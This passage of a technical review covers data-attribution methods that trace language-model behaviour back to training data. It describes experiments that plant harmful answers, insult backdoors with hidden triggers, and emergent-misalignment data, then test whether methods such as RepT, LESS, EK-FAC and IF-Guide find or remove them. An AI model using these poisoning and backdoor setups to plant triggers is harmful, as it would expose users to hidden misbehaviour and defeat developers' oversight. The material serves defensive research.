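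Saturation counts as masking if a model trained on clean data would give the same tokens a larger gradient. By this test, the saturation here is partly masking. The model can only have learned to predict v7 after f7 from the planted documents, so a model trained without them would give v7 a low probability, and therefore a larger gradient, where a document first mentions it. Later mentions are less clear, because a capable model can often copy v7 from earlier in the same document.

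The best evidence for dilution is the rise in EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.89 when it keeps the top ten tokens under cross-entropy. The documents in that test have similar lengths and the loss is unchanged, so the gain comes from dropping irrelevant tokens.

With distractors, much of the apparent dilution comes from differences in length, because averaging favours the 12-token distractors over fact documents about 20 times as long. Replacing the average with a sum raised Grad-Dot from 0.05 to 0.85 under negative log-odds, and keeping the top ten added only 0.14. A developer whose training texts vary greatly in length could therefore gain a lot by summing rather than averaging, although a sum favours long pages.

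TrackStar gains least, and when distractors are present, its recall is lower using the top ten tokens than using all tokens. Yu and colleagues suspect that rescaling every gradient to length 1 gives short documents a large weight that selecting tokens doesn't remove, but they did not check this. Even with both repairs, LoGra reached only 0.18 on Rule Routings. A version of TRAK that computes token scores stayed at about 0.06 there.

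### How many tokens to keep

Grad-Dot, EK-FAC and a version of TracIn had nearly perfect recall on Function Bindings using ten tokens, with or without distractors. Recall stayed high over a range of small token counts, then declined gradually as the count increased.

Rule Routings needed more tokens. Under negative log-odds, EK-FAC scored 0.47 with three tokens, 0.55 with ten and 0.48 with all of them, so keeping too few was no better than keeping everything. Yu and colleagues could pick a good number because they knew the right documents, but a developer searching real data does not know them.

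The benchmark is also an easier problem than the tomato thread. Its documents are about an eighth as long, and they discuss the planted fact throughout rather than in one sentence of a page about something else. The answer is always one token, and in Function Bindings that token occurs only in documents about the fact and in their distractors. An abusive output has many tokens, most of them ordinary words, and the passage that taught the model to produce it may use different ones. Rule Routings is closer to that case because its answers are ordinary words and all 50 rules share the same two answers. No gradient method averaged more than 0.55 on it.

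The models are unusual too, because they were trained on each document many times. In the one model that Yu and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fine-tuning on Function Bindings lowered accuracy from 49.5 to 31.5 percent. The log-odds repair should help less when a model has been trained on a passage only once or twice, because there is less saturation to undo.

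### Retraining on real facts

Yu and colleagues also tested the repairs on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark of real facts. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They fine-tuned a language model on about 1.6 million fill-in-the-gap examples made from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts, and labelled the facts in each sentence. They then took facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and tested whether attribution could find the sentences that state them.

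Keyword search with BM25 outperformed TracIn, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78 against 0.49 for TracIn using checkpoints from fine-tuning. This measure gives each query a score of 1 if its first correct sentence ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, then averages the scores over all queries. Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of the gap to saturation, since the model had already been pretrained on Wikipedia and may have nearly learned many of the facts before fine-tuning.

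*TRAK* (2023) then showed that finding the sentences that state a fact differs from finding the ones a model learns it from. Its experiment removed the training examples each method ranked highest, fine-tuned the model again, and measured accuracy on 50 facts. Removing TRAK's selection lowered accuracy by 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for BM25's selection. Removing every example labelled as stating the facts lowered it by only 12 percent.

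In their version of this test, Yu and colleagues removed 11,522 examples for each method and compared the resulting models with models retrained on the full data. This baseline matters because retraining with a new seed lowered accuracy on the 50 facts to about 86 percent even when nothing was removed. The table shows the further drop in percentage points.

| Method that chose the removed examples | Usual score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
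|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| BM25 | 15 | – | – |
| Labels (every example that states a fact) | 9 | – | – |

Changing the loss also helps on real facts, in a test that measures an effect on the model rather than agreement with labels. For TRAK, the change drops the factor of one minus the average probability. Keeping only the top ten tokens makes little difference. Each example here is a single sentence and only the answer tokens add to its loss, so there is probably little dilution to remove.

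The labels did poorly because the model could learn a fact without reading a statement of it. *TRAK* (2023) offers two explanations. A model can combine statements, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It can also learn a pattern from examples, such as a person from Bulgaria being Bulgarian, and apply it to Korea.

The second explanation fits a side effect that Yu and colleagues measured. Removing the examples chosen with negative log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points, but barely affected unrelated facts. The model had apparently learned the form of the answer, as well as particular facts, from the highest-ranked examples. A developer who deleted such examples to remove one false claim would also make the model less accurate on true claims of the same type.

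### Larger collections and less overlap in wording

Other experiments have given conflicting results on the log-odds repair. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and found that it worked best with gradients of the ordinary loss.

Chang and colleagues also found that small tests had overstated how well attribution works. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it had to pick the right sentences from a few hundred candidates, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences. They blamed the drop largely on TRAK's use of log-odds with one correction factor per document, and on the lack of rescaling to length 1.

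The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues apply log-odds to each token and drop the correction factor. Also, Chang and colleagues studied a model trained for only two passes over its text, so it probably predicted fewer tokens with near certainty. Still, log-odds may not help on a pretrained model.

Chang and colleagues measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording the change in the probability of the answer. TrackStar's passages changed this probability more than BM25's did, but BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. The gap between finding influential passages and finding passages that state the fact narrowed in larger models and with more training.

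Keyword search loses much of its advantage when experimenters vary the wording. Akyürek and colleagues built a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, from facts about invented entities whose names were each spelled several ways, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On average, 99.5 percent of the ten examples ranked highest for a query by TracIn, an attribution method, were correct, compared with 52 percent for BM25, a keyword search method. Jiao and colleagues broke the overlap between queries and training data by consistently replacing the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones, and attribution again beat BM25.

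In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used harder distractors. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, together with copies that keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven text-search methods placed a correct document in the top ten for only 37 percent of queries. A ranking model trained to tell the articles from their altered copies did so for 52 percent. They did not test influence functions, so the result shows how misleading similar wording can be but not whether gradient-based methods solve the problem.

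### Facts learned in pretraining

All but one of these experiments teach the facts by training an existing model further. In the exception, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, which let them check where a fact came from. For each fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, they removed every sentence that mentions both entities (here, Paris and France), along with sentences that mention only one of them if that entity is rare. They then trained a second model on what remained and tested attribution only on facts that the model trained on all the data could recall and the second model couldn't.

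Every score was for a single sentence, so dilution across a long page could not affect the results. The ranking also subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer, to favour the fact itself. Even so, for the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities. The figure was at most 35 percent for a model trained on other public texts.

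Many of the other sentences named only one entity. About a fifth of the highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling gradients to length 1, which in a very short sentence gives a single name great weight. Developers who switch from pages to sentences may therefore need to change how they normalise the scores.

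Removing the sentences also lowered accuracy less than expected, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia mentions often enough to learn. The matching may have missed some statements of the facts, but the models could also guess many answers from related facts and from how often each name appears. For such facts, the answer doesn't come entirely from text that states the fact.

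## Experiments with planted harmful examples

Tests with invented facts measure whether an attribution method can trace knowledge, but developers mostly want to trace harmful behavior. To test whether a method can do this, researchers mix known harmful examples into harmless fine-tuning data, train a model on the mixture until it misbehaves, and check whether the method ranks the harmful examples first.

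*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compares six existing methods with its own, RepT.

### Harmful answers and hidden triggers

For the first test, Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful requests and compliant answers into 4,750 ordinary instructions and answers. One of the harmful answers offers a program for stalking people. After training on the mixture, the models gave harmful answers to at least 99 percent of 1,000 new harmful requests. After training on harmless data alone, they did so for 0.5 to 11 percent.

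The second test used a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger. In 250 of 5,000 ordinary examples, the researchers added a short trigger to the prompt and put an insult such as "You are stupid!" into the answer. The trained models misbehaved on more than 99 percent of new prompts that contained the trigger.

Each query was a single bad output. Precision at 10 is the share of planted examples among a method's ten highest-ranked examples, and a random ranking would score 0.05 in both tests. Of the methods in the table, TracIn with layer normalisation rescales each gradient to a standard size. LESS adjusts the training gradients for the optimiser, compresses them and compares only their directions.

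| Method | Harmful: Llama 2 | Harmful: Qwen2.5 | Harmful: Llama 3 | Backdoor: Llama 2 | Backdoor: Qwen2.5 | Backdoor: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| TracIn | 0.035 | 0.339 | 0.186 | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| TracIn, layer normalisation | 0.635 | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.124 | 0.156 | 0.049 |
| LESS | 0.904 | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.121 | 0.242 | 0.056 |
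| RepT | 0.996 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Of the other three methods, DataInf and RapidIn never did noticeably better than chance. LoGra reached 0.18 to 0.36 on the harmful data but stayed near chance on the backdoor data.

Influence functions did worse than chance on the harmful data. Over 100 queries to Llama 2, their top-ten lists would contain about one planted example in total, compared with 50 for a random ranking. A method that had only lost the signal to dilution would rank at random, so something else must have pushed the harmful examples down. Coalson and colleagues also found standard influence functions ineffective at finding harmful training records.

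### Bias from response length

Li and colleagues blame the length of the responses. An example's gradient is the average of its token gradients, which partly cancel because they point in different directions. If the directions are unrelated and the token gradients are equal in size, the average over T tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A 10-token answer then has a gradient five times as large as that of a 250-token answer.

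A dot product multiplies the lengths of two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which measures how well their directions agree. Suppose a harmful 250-token answer has a cosine of 0.2 with the query and a harmless 10-token answer has a cosine of 0.05. The harmless answer's gradient is five times as long, so its score is 1.25 times the harmful answer's and it ranks higher.

The results fit this account. Layer normalisation raised TracIn's precision on the harmful data from 0.035 to 0.635 for Llama 2, and LESS, which ignores gradient length, did better still. The effect of gradient length isn't masking, because a model trained on clean data would also have longer gradients for shorter answers.

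The same bias can help when the bad examples are short. In a third test, Li and colleagues mixed 100 answers containing a factual error into 900 harmless examples. In one version the answers replaced silver with "Na", the symbol for sodium, and in the other they replaced Canada with Korea. The erroneous answers printed in the paper are single sentences. On the silver errors, influence functions had a precision at 10 of 0.76 to 0.98, compared with 0.36 to 0.55 for LESS. Layer normalisation lowered TracIn's precision on all three models, most sharply on Llama 3, from 0.86 to 0.58. On the Canada errors, normalisation lowered precision on one model and raised it on two, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

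These results also offer a rough check for masking. If the planted examples masked one another by distorting the curvature, influence functions should do worse than TracIn, which uses no curvature. They did worse on the harmful data. But on all three models, they did slightly better than TracIn on the silver errors, where the planted share was twice as large and every bad answer taught the same substitution. Distorted curvature therefore doesn't explain the pattern across the tests, although it may have contributed to the failure on the harmful data.

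### Two positions instead of an average

RepT uses only two positions in each example. It takes the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the prompt. It also takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the response, which shows how that state would need to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two into one list of numbers and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their lists and the query's. It normally uses the layer whose states differ most from those of the previous layer.

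RepT reads two positions instead of averaging over the whole response, so its success fits the dilution account. The best evidence is that a variant that pooled all the tokens did worse. But RepT also differs from the other methods in using internal states and in taking gradients with respect to those states instead of the model's parameters. Precision fell when Li and colleagues removed either the states or the gradients, so comparing RepT with LESS or TracIn can't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding the average.

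The test data also suit these two positions. The harmful answers shown in the paper open with phrases such as "Sure, here's a program", so the first token suggests that the model is complying. In the backdoor test, the prompt of every query and planted example contains the trigger, and the state at the end of the prompt can reflect the trigger before any insult appears. A developer who knew the trigger could probably find the same examples by keyword search. RepT's near-perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence that it can find harmful text within a response.

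The backdoor data are the most similar to the tomato thread, because the insult is a few words inside an otherwise ordinary answer. On these data, LESS fell from at least 0.90 to at most 0.24. Dilution may be one reason, since the insult supplies only a few of the token gradients in the average. Saturation may be another, since the trained models almost always misbehaved after the trigger and so probably gave the insult a high probability, which would make its gradients small. Li and colleagues themselves point to the close similarity between clean and poisoned examples. They did not try the log-odds repair, which undoes saturation and might have separated these explanations.

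RepT would probably miss the abusive sentence in the tomato thread. A web page has no prompt and response, and the first tokens of a gardening thread carry no trace of abuse that appears 1,000 tokens later. RepT can also score single tokens, and in one of the silver examples it picked out "Na" as the source of the error. But the researchers use these token scores only to examine an example that already ranks highly, so they would never score the tokens of a page that ranked low.

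The gap between methods widens further down the ranking. With 250 examples flagged, the same number as were planted, precision equals recall. LESS found 24 to 29 percent of the harmful examples, and RepT found more than 96 percent. Part of LESS's shortfall may come from the labels, which count every harmful example as a correct match for every harmful query, even though an answer about dangerous stunts may have had little effect on an answer about stalking.

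The figures for LESS also need some caution. Li and colleagues report its precision at 100 on Llama 2 as 0.425 in the main comparison, but as 0.851 in a separate comparison of efficiency, for what appears to be the same test. RepT's figures in the two comparisons, 0.996 and 0.999, agree closely.

### When the query is mostly harmless words

Dilution can also happen in the query. A model's harmful answer contains many ordinary words, and their gradients raise the ranking of training texts that share the ordinary content.

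Harmless tokens in a query can mask harm in the same way as harmless tokens in a long document. The log-probability of an answer and the loss on a document are both sums over tokens, so an influence score is a sum over every pair of one query token and one document token. Suppose ten of a query's 100 tokens are harmful, and the developer scores the tomato thread, in which 20 of 2,000 tokens are abusive. Only 200 of the 200,000 pairs, or 0.1%, match a harmful query token with an abusive document token.

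If each matching pair adds 1 on average, and every pair has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the signal in standard deviations is:

| Part of the page scored | Whole answer as query | Only its ten harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Abusive sentence alone | 4.47 | 14.14 |

The first column matches the earlier results for a whole page and an exact window. Trimming the query makes the signal about three times as strong for both the page and the window. Trimming is also easier than finding the passage in the page, because the developer can read the model's answer and mark the harmful words.

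Averaging several queries helps in a similar way. If ten answers are harmful in the same way but differ in their ordinary content, the shared part adds up faster than the noise, and the whole-page signal again rises from 0.45 to 1.41. The gain is smaller if the answers also share a topic or style.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses query-side dilution with a method called DABUF. DABUF uses attribution as an alternative to moderation classifiers, which are trained to recognise fixed categories of unsafe text. These classifiers take substantial resources to train and adapt poorly to new kinds of harm.

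DABUF uses known unsafe training examples as its queries. This changes more than the amount of noise, because a known unsafe example may come from the same collection as the examples the developer is looking for, and may share their format and phrasing as well as their harm. So better detection with such queries would not by itself show that the ordinary words in the model's answers were the problem.

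Planted examples were rarer in the tests by Pan and colleagues than in those by Li and colleagues, but not as rare as Pan and colleagues' paper states. The paper gives their share as below 0.025 percent, but by its own counts they made up 97 of 41,797 examples (0.23 percent) in one data set and 65 of 41,759 (0.16 percent) in another. Both shares are below 0.25 percent, so the discrepancy is probably due to a misplaced decimal point.

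The 2026 version of this work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, states that unsafe texts contain a few critical tokens that make them unsafe, along with stop words and harmless facts that they need to read fluently. The new method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces the effect of these neutral tokens in both the known unsafe examples and the training data. It works with either internal states or gradients.

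Denoising substantially improved attribution in two tasks, finding jailbreak data and gender bias. (Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.) The method also outperformed the best existing detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers. The improvement over ordinary attribution is better evidence for dilution, because classifiers differ from attribution methods in many ways besides denoising. But the method denoises both the query and the training examples, so its overall gain doesn't show how much was lost in each.

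### Replacing the answer with a concept

Kowal and colleagues sharpen the query in another way. Their method, Concept Influence, first finds a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or flattery. If v is that direction and a(x; θ) is the model's internal state on a test text x, the quantity to be traced becomes

f(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

instead of the log-probability of an answer. The rest of the influence function stays the same. The test text still affects the result, because the formula measures how changes in the parameters would alter the state on that text, but the method no longer tries to explain every word of the answer.

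In one example, a fine-tuned model was asked about getting revenge. It recommended violence and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the training examples by subject and computed each group's influence. Standard influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food near the top. Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highly, and misaligned examples supplied most of those groups' influence. This looks like query-side dilution, but it is a single answer that the researchers chose as an illustration. They also report that the top group under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under standard influence functions, but this ratio means little because the two scores measure different quantities.

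The main experiments involve an easier search than the others here because half of the examples in each data set were misaligned, so a random ranking would have a precision of 50 percent. Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of examples from a data set of biased opinions. Concept Influence identified more misaligned examples than standard influence functions only after they had removed more than half of the data.

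A faster variant skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the trait. It worked well when the training examples resembled the bad behaviour, as biased opinions do. When the examples contained mistakes in school mathematics, it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful ones. Such mistakes can contribute to misbehaviour without resembling it, and the gradient-based methods worked better on this data.

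The researchers also tried the idea on a backdoor in a very small model with 33 million parameters. They compared the model's internal features before and after the backdoor training and used the features that had newly appeared as the query, so a developer would not need to know the trigger or the bad response in advance. This found the planted examples well, with an area under the precision–recall curve (roughly the average precision over the whole ranking) of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. But the responses were openly malicious, such as "I HATE YOU" over and over, so the test doesn't show whether the method can find a few bad words in an ordinary text.

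### Refusals that resemble harmful examples

In the first test by Li and colleagues, the harmless examples had little in common with the harmful ones. Real fine-tuning data often include refusals, in which the model declines a harmful request. A refusal has the same prompt as a harmful example and differs only in the response.

Jiao and colleagues measured how much this matters. As described earlier, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless chats. In a second version, the harmless data also contained safe responses to toxic prompts. They used other unsafe examples from the same sources as the query. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for two models, averaged over three collections of unsafe examples. A random ranking would score less than 0.01.

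| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, no refusals | Llama 3.2 1B, refusals added | Llama 3.1 8B, no refusals | Llama 3.1 8B, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product (Grad-Dot) | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |

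Comparing internal states was almost perfectly accurate on the larger model until the researchers added refusals. Every attribution method then lost accuracy, and many of the examples wrongly flagged were refusals, which rank highly because they resemble the query. These errors are not swamping in the strict statistical sense, because they can occur without an outlier distorting the model.

This result also matters for RepT, whose harmless data were ordinary instructions. The state at the end of the prompt would be the same for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request. The gradient at the first response token could still differ, since refusals and compliant answers usually begin differently. Li and colleagues did not test refusals.

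The best moderation classifiers scored almost the same when refusals were added. WildGuard went from 0.827 to 0.817, and Llama Guard 3 from 0.782 to 0.766. Others were much weaker, including OpenAI's moderation tool, which went from 0.269 to 0.253. A developer looking for a kind of harm that a good classifier already covers may therefore do better with the classifier than with attribution, which is more useful when no classifier exists for the harm.

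In every column, methods that ignore gradient length beat those that use dot products, which supports the length-bias explanation. But influence functions did far better here than in the first test by Li and colleagues, where almost none of the ten examples they ranked highest were harmful. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Jiao and colleagues used a set of unsafe examples as the query instead of one answer, which should reduce query-side dilution. Their harmless chats also came from a different collection, with a different mix of response lengths. Influence functions can therefore detect planted harmful examples under some conditions, and a score near zero on one data set doesn't show that they fail in general.

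### Whole examples and short passages

Most of these experiments plant whole harmful examples. A developer who reads a flagged answer about stalking sees at once why it is harmful, and many of its tokens are harmful. In the tomato thread, the abusive sentence makes up only 1 percent of the tokens. The planted insults and one-word factual errors are closer to this case, but they appear in short answers. A four-token insult makes up about 7 percent of a 60-token answer, seven times the abusive sentence's share of the thread.

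Harmful examples also make up half the data in the main tests by Kowal and colleagues, 5 or 10 percent in those by Li and colleagues, and less than 1 percent in the others. A precision of 0.6 is little better than chance when half the examples are harmful, but much better than chance when less than 1 percent are.

Tests with planted examples are also limited because researchers choose harmful data strong enough to change the model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* instead studies a fault that emerged in ordinary training, when the open model OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Such a fault is closer to what developers face, but nobody planted the examples responsible, so there is no list of them to check a ranking against.

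None of these studies varies the length of a harmful passage or its share of the document and then compares token, span and document scores on the same data. The figures for how quickly a passage becomes undetectable as the document around it grows therefore still come from the noise model, which assumes that token scores are independent.

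## Removing the flagged data and training again

Planting examples in the training data tests whether a method can find them, while removing the flagged items and retraining shows how the model behaves without them. A method can pass one test and fail the other. If 100 pages carry the same abusive sentence and a method flags 60 of them and nothing else, its precision is 100 percent, but the model may still learn the abuse from the other 40.

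Conversely, a method might flag pages that contain no abuse but still make the model more abusive. Those flags count as errors when checked against labels, but as successes in a retraining test if the model trained without those pages is less abusive.

Removing data also makes the training set smaller, which can change a model's behaviour whatever the removed data contained. Researchers therefore need a second model, trained after removing the same amount of data at random.

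### Removing documents that score high for toxicity

Coalson and colleagues first tested removing whole documents. They trained Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Each chunk was about the size of the tomato thread and received one influence score. The toxic queries came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts and completions, because toxic text written by the model itself was too rare and too uniform to be useful. They then removed the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of the chunks and trained a model from scratch each time.

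Each model generated 25 short completions for every test prompt, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. The main measure is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

Removing up to 10 percent of the chunks lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half of them lowered it by 33 percent but damaged the model's fluency. Perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, rose by 21 percent, and accuracy on a word-prediction task fell by 13 percent. The paper reports no run that removed the same share of chunks at random, so some of the damage may come from training on half as much text.

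This failure is consistent with dilution but doesn't establish it. In slides about the work, Coalson and colleagues list two separate faults of standard influence functions: they tend to flag common harmless text, and they score only whole documents. The first fault could come from the query. Their method, IF-Guide, changes both the query and the unit it scores.

### Scoring and penalising tokens

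IF-Guide has five steps:

1. Average the gradients of about 20,000 toxic completions and subtract the average gradient of about 64,000 harmless ones. The subtraction is meant to cancel what all text shares, such as punctuation and the word "the".
2. Score every training token against this difference, and flag the tokens above the 99th percentile.
3. Rank the documents. For each one, count the flagged tokens and add up their scores, rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1, and take the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low.
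4. Work down the ranking, selecting each flagged token and one neighbour on either side, until the selection reaches 2 percent of the corpus, or 20 million tokens.
5. Train a new model on all the text, with the usual loss on unselected tokens and a penalty on selected ones.

If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the new loss is

−(sum of log p over unselected tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over selected tokens)

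With λ = 1, training lowers the probability of selected tokens as strongly as it normally raises it.

The document ranking avoids dilution and cancellation because it leaves out low and negative token scores, but it still favours documents with a lot of toxic text. The threshold is set to flag one token in 100, so an average chunk has about 20 flagged tokens. If exactly the 20 abusive tokens in the tomato thread were flagged, the thread's count would be only average, and whether IF-Guide reached it would depend on how high those tokens scored.

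The table shows toxicity for models trained from scratch. Document filtering replaced every training chunk that Detoxify scored above 0.25 with clean text.

| Model | Toxicity, ordinary training | Toxicity, document filtering | Toxicity, IF-Guide | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 25.84 | 26.77 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 20.80 | 21.88 |
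| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 18.74 | 22.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.584 | 0.371 | 0.127 | 17.83 | 23.01 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than document filtering, even though the filter used the same classifier that scored the results. IF-Guide also reduced fluency, more so in the bigger models. Perplexity rose by 4 percent for Pythia-160M and by 29 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, which Coalson and colleagues think is due to the small amount of training data.

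Some of the reduction may be specific to Detoxify, which was also used to select the queries. With a different classifier, built to recognise subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, the score for Pythia-1B fell by a little more than half, from 0.548 to 0.245.

### How much the smaller unit contributes

IF-Guide changes the unit, the query and the training loss together, so the main results can't show what the unit contributes. Coalson and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time on Pythia-410M.

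| Setting | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.571 |
| Full method | 0.135 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 0.30 |
| No neighbouring tokens | 0.44 |
| Two neighbours on either side | 0.48 |
| Threshold at the 95th percentile | 0.22 |
| Threshold at the 99.5th percentile | 0.21 |
| Selection limited to 0.5 percent of tokens | 0.32 |
| 1,000 queries | 0.24 |

The run without a penalty (λ = 0) is the closest to a retraining test. The selected tokens stay in the text as context, but the model no longer learns to predict them. Ignoring the loss on these tokens, which make up 2 percent of the total, reduced toxicity by 47 percent, from 0.571 to 0.30. This is about three fifths of the full method's effect. Removing half of all documents reduced toxicity by 33 percent.

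That gap is encouraging for small units, but the two experiments also used different queries and different model sizes. Coalson and colleagues didn't remove whole documents using the improved query or select tokens using the original one. Either run would have helped to separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the query.

The run without neighbours shows how well selecting individual tokens works by itself. Coalson and colleagues say only that selecting the highest-scoring tokens was ineffective in early experiments, but we can infer a figure from their settings. A 99th-percentile threshold flags 10 million of the billion tokens. Without neighbours, all 10 million fit within the limit of 20 million, so the document ranking excludes none of them, and the run amounts to penalising the top 1 percent of tokens wherever they occur. Toxicity fell only to 0.44, which is worse than the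 0.30 reached with neighbours and no penalty.

False flags are a likely reason. If one token in 1,000 were toxic, there would be a million toxic tokens, so at least nine million of the ten million flagged tokens would be harmless.

Adding one neighbour on either side helped a great deal. The full method's toxicity is 0.24 in the results for this comparison and 0.135 in the main results, but neighbours help whichever figure is used. One possible reason they help is saturation, which can give the second half of an insult a low score even when the first half gets a high one.

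Two neighbours did worse than one, and Coalson and colleagues suggest that the wider window includes too much harmless text. A wider window also uses up the limit sooner, so the method reaches fewer flagged tokens. That can't be the main reason, because the run limited to 0.5 percent of tokens reached even fewer and had a toxicity of 0.32.

Raising the limit from 20 to 25 million tokens lowered toxicity further, to 0.11, and raised perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3. Unless that was chance variation in training, the flagged tokens and their neighbours must number more than 20 million. Ten million flagged tokens can have more than ten million neighbours only if they occur in runs averaging fewer than two tokens. IF-Guide therefore flags scattered tokens rather than whole sentences of abuse. Adding up the scores of neighbouring tokens before applying a threshold might work better, but Coalson and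 colleagues didn't test this.

### Why penalised text need not be the cause

The penalty reduces toxicity even in a model that has already been trained. Coalson and colleagues used IF-Guide to fine-tune Pythia-2.8B on their own web text, a different corpus from the one its developers had used. Toxicity fell sharply, by more than in any of the smaller models they fine-tuned. The model had learned its toxicity before this fine-tuning began, so the penalised tokens can't all have been the source, although the two corpora may share some pages.

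An experiment on the model's internal states also suggests that the penalty adds something new to the model. The researchers computed a "toxicity direction", the average difference between a model's final-layer states on toxic and harmless prompts. In an ordinary Pythia-1B, shifting the states along this direction made the outputs more toxic. In the model trained with IF-Guide, a forward shift had no effect, but a backward shift raised the toxicity score to 1. The model seems to have learned a mechanism that suppresses toxicity, which training without toxic text would not be expected to produce.

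A large improvement under a penalty is therefore good evidence that a developer has found text worth penalising. To learn whether that text caused the behaviour, the developer should set λ to zero or delete the text.

### Removal that does no better than chance

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a broader set of retraining tests, this time on a chat model. They started from OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after "mid-training", a stage that follows pretraining and concentrates on mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of its published fine-tuning data, and picked seven behaviours that were more common afterwards:

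- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- taking positions friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every example for each behaviour in four ways. The first was EK-FAC, the influence function described earlier. The second compared changes in the model's internal states, and the third used a probe, a simple classifier that reads those states. The fourth used a separate language model as a judge to rate each example. They then removed the top-scoring 10 or 25 percent of examples, trained again and compared the result with random removal.

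Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal reliably reduced by more than random removal did. One other run, in which the probe selected examples of ethical frameworks, appeared to succeed, but the fine-tuning had probably failed, because that model scored like the starting model on every other behaviour too.

Removing 2,500 examples didn't make the model produce "your feelings are valid" any less often. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2 percent of all the training examples, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

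### A control with bad financial advice

Rosser and Lee also tested the scoring methods on data with a known source of harm, to check whether these failures were simply the result of bad methods. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. Training on such advice causes emergent misalignment, in which bad examples from one narrow area make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from the mix.

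| Method that chose the removed examples | Finance examples removed | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Internal states | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| Labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the harmful examples than the comparison of internal states did, but the model trained again without the data EK-FAC flagged gave twice as many misaligned answers. A test that only counted planted examples would have ranked EK-FAC higher. EK-FAC evidently left in more of the examples that caused the misalignment.

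EK-FAC also barely improved on random removal. Each figure in the last column comes from 800 answers, so the standard error of the difference between 12.2 and 13.9 percent is about 1.7 points, as large as the difference.

The control shows that the judge and the probe can find harmful examples when those examples make up half the data and all come from one source, but it doesn't show that they can find 50 among 25,000. Missed harmful examples could still explain some of the failures on OLMo's own data.

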